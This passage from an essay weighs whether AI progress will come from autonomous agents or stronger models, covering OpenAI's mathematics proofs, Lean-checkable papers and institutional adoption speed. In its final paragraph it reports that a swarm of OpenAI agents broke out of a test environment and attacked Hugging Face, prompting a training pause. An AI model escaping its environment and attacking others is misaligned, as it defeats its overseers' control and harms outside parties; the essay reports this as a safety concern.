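However, the number of prompts measures how much a person contributed, not how long the model worked. Several very different processes can follow one prompt:

- The model may reason in writing for hours without using any tools. This is scaling of thinking time, and the model is not an agent as defined here.
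- It may run in a loop, testing examples with code, sending attempts to a proof checker and revising them. This is a long autonomous run, and the person who sent the prompt sees only the result.
- The system may start hundreds of separate attempts and keep the best. Each attempt could be short, so the success would owe more to repetition and selection than to persistence.

All three count as highly autonomous on the scale of Feng and colleagues, because the user makes a request and then only observes. Prompting and autonomy are therefore not opposites, since a single prompt can easily start a long autonomous run that isn't visible from the prompt itself. Telling the processes apart would take records of how long each run lasted and which tools it used. A better test would be to give the same model the same problems with its tools switched off, and then again with a tight limit on thinking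 time. If the model still found most of the solutions without tools, it would deserve the credit.

Whichever process OpenAI used, the results are weak evidence of how agents would do in ordinary jobs. The model gets the whole mathematical problem at the start, and it has no customer to consult, no permissions to respect and nothing it can accidentally delete. Failed attempts also do little harm. A laboratory can accept a 9 per cent success rate if it can tell the good proofs from the bad ones, and the Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A firm would switch off an agent that mishandled nine invoices out of ten.

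These results weaken one part of the case for agents. People can get great value from AI without handing over a whole job, by asking a well-chosen question and making every other decision themselves.

### Do institutions set the pace either way?

Someone still has to read the mathematics. If one mathematician needed a week for each manuscript, 722 of them would take almost 14 years. Leaving out the 45 per cent with checkable code would cut this to under eight years, though a person would still have to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. Many mathematicians can share the work, but they also have to teach and write their own papers.

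Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a general argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that the timing of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, whether the next leap comes from agents or from stronger models matters less than either side supposes, because hospitals, courts and companies will have to change their procedures for both.

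Their view applies most strongly to agents. A doctor can start using a better chatbot right away, but before a hospital lets an agent order tests, it must decide who is liable if the agent orders the wrong one.

AI companies are the hardest case for the argument that institutions adopt AI slowly, because these companies write their own rules, employ people who like new tools and can reorganise within weeks. If AI research is the work that matters most, as supporters of the agents-first view believe, slow institutions elsewhere might not delay the next generation of models. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. Even if a laboratory developed models much faster, the rest of the world would still change at its own speed.

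Laboratories can also slow their own work. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. OpenAI, which has the most detailed public plan for an automated researcher, is thus unsure how fast it should build one, and it cannot settle that question by estimating what agents can do.
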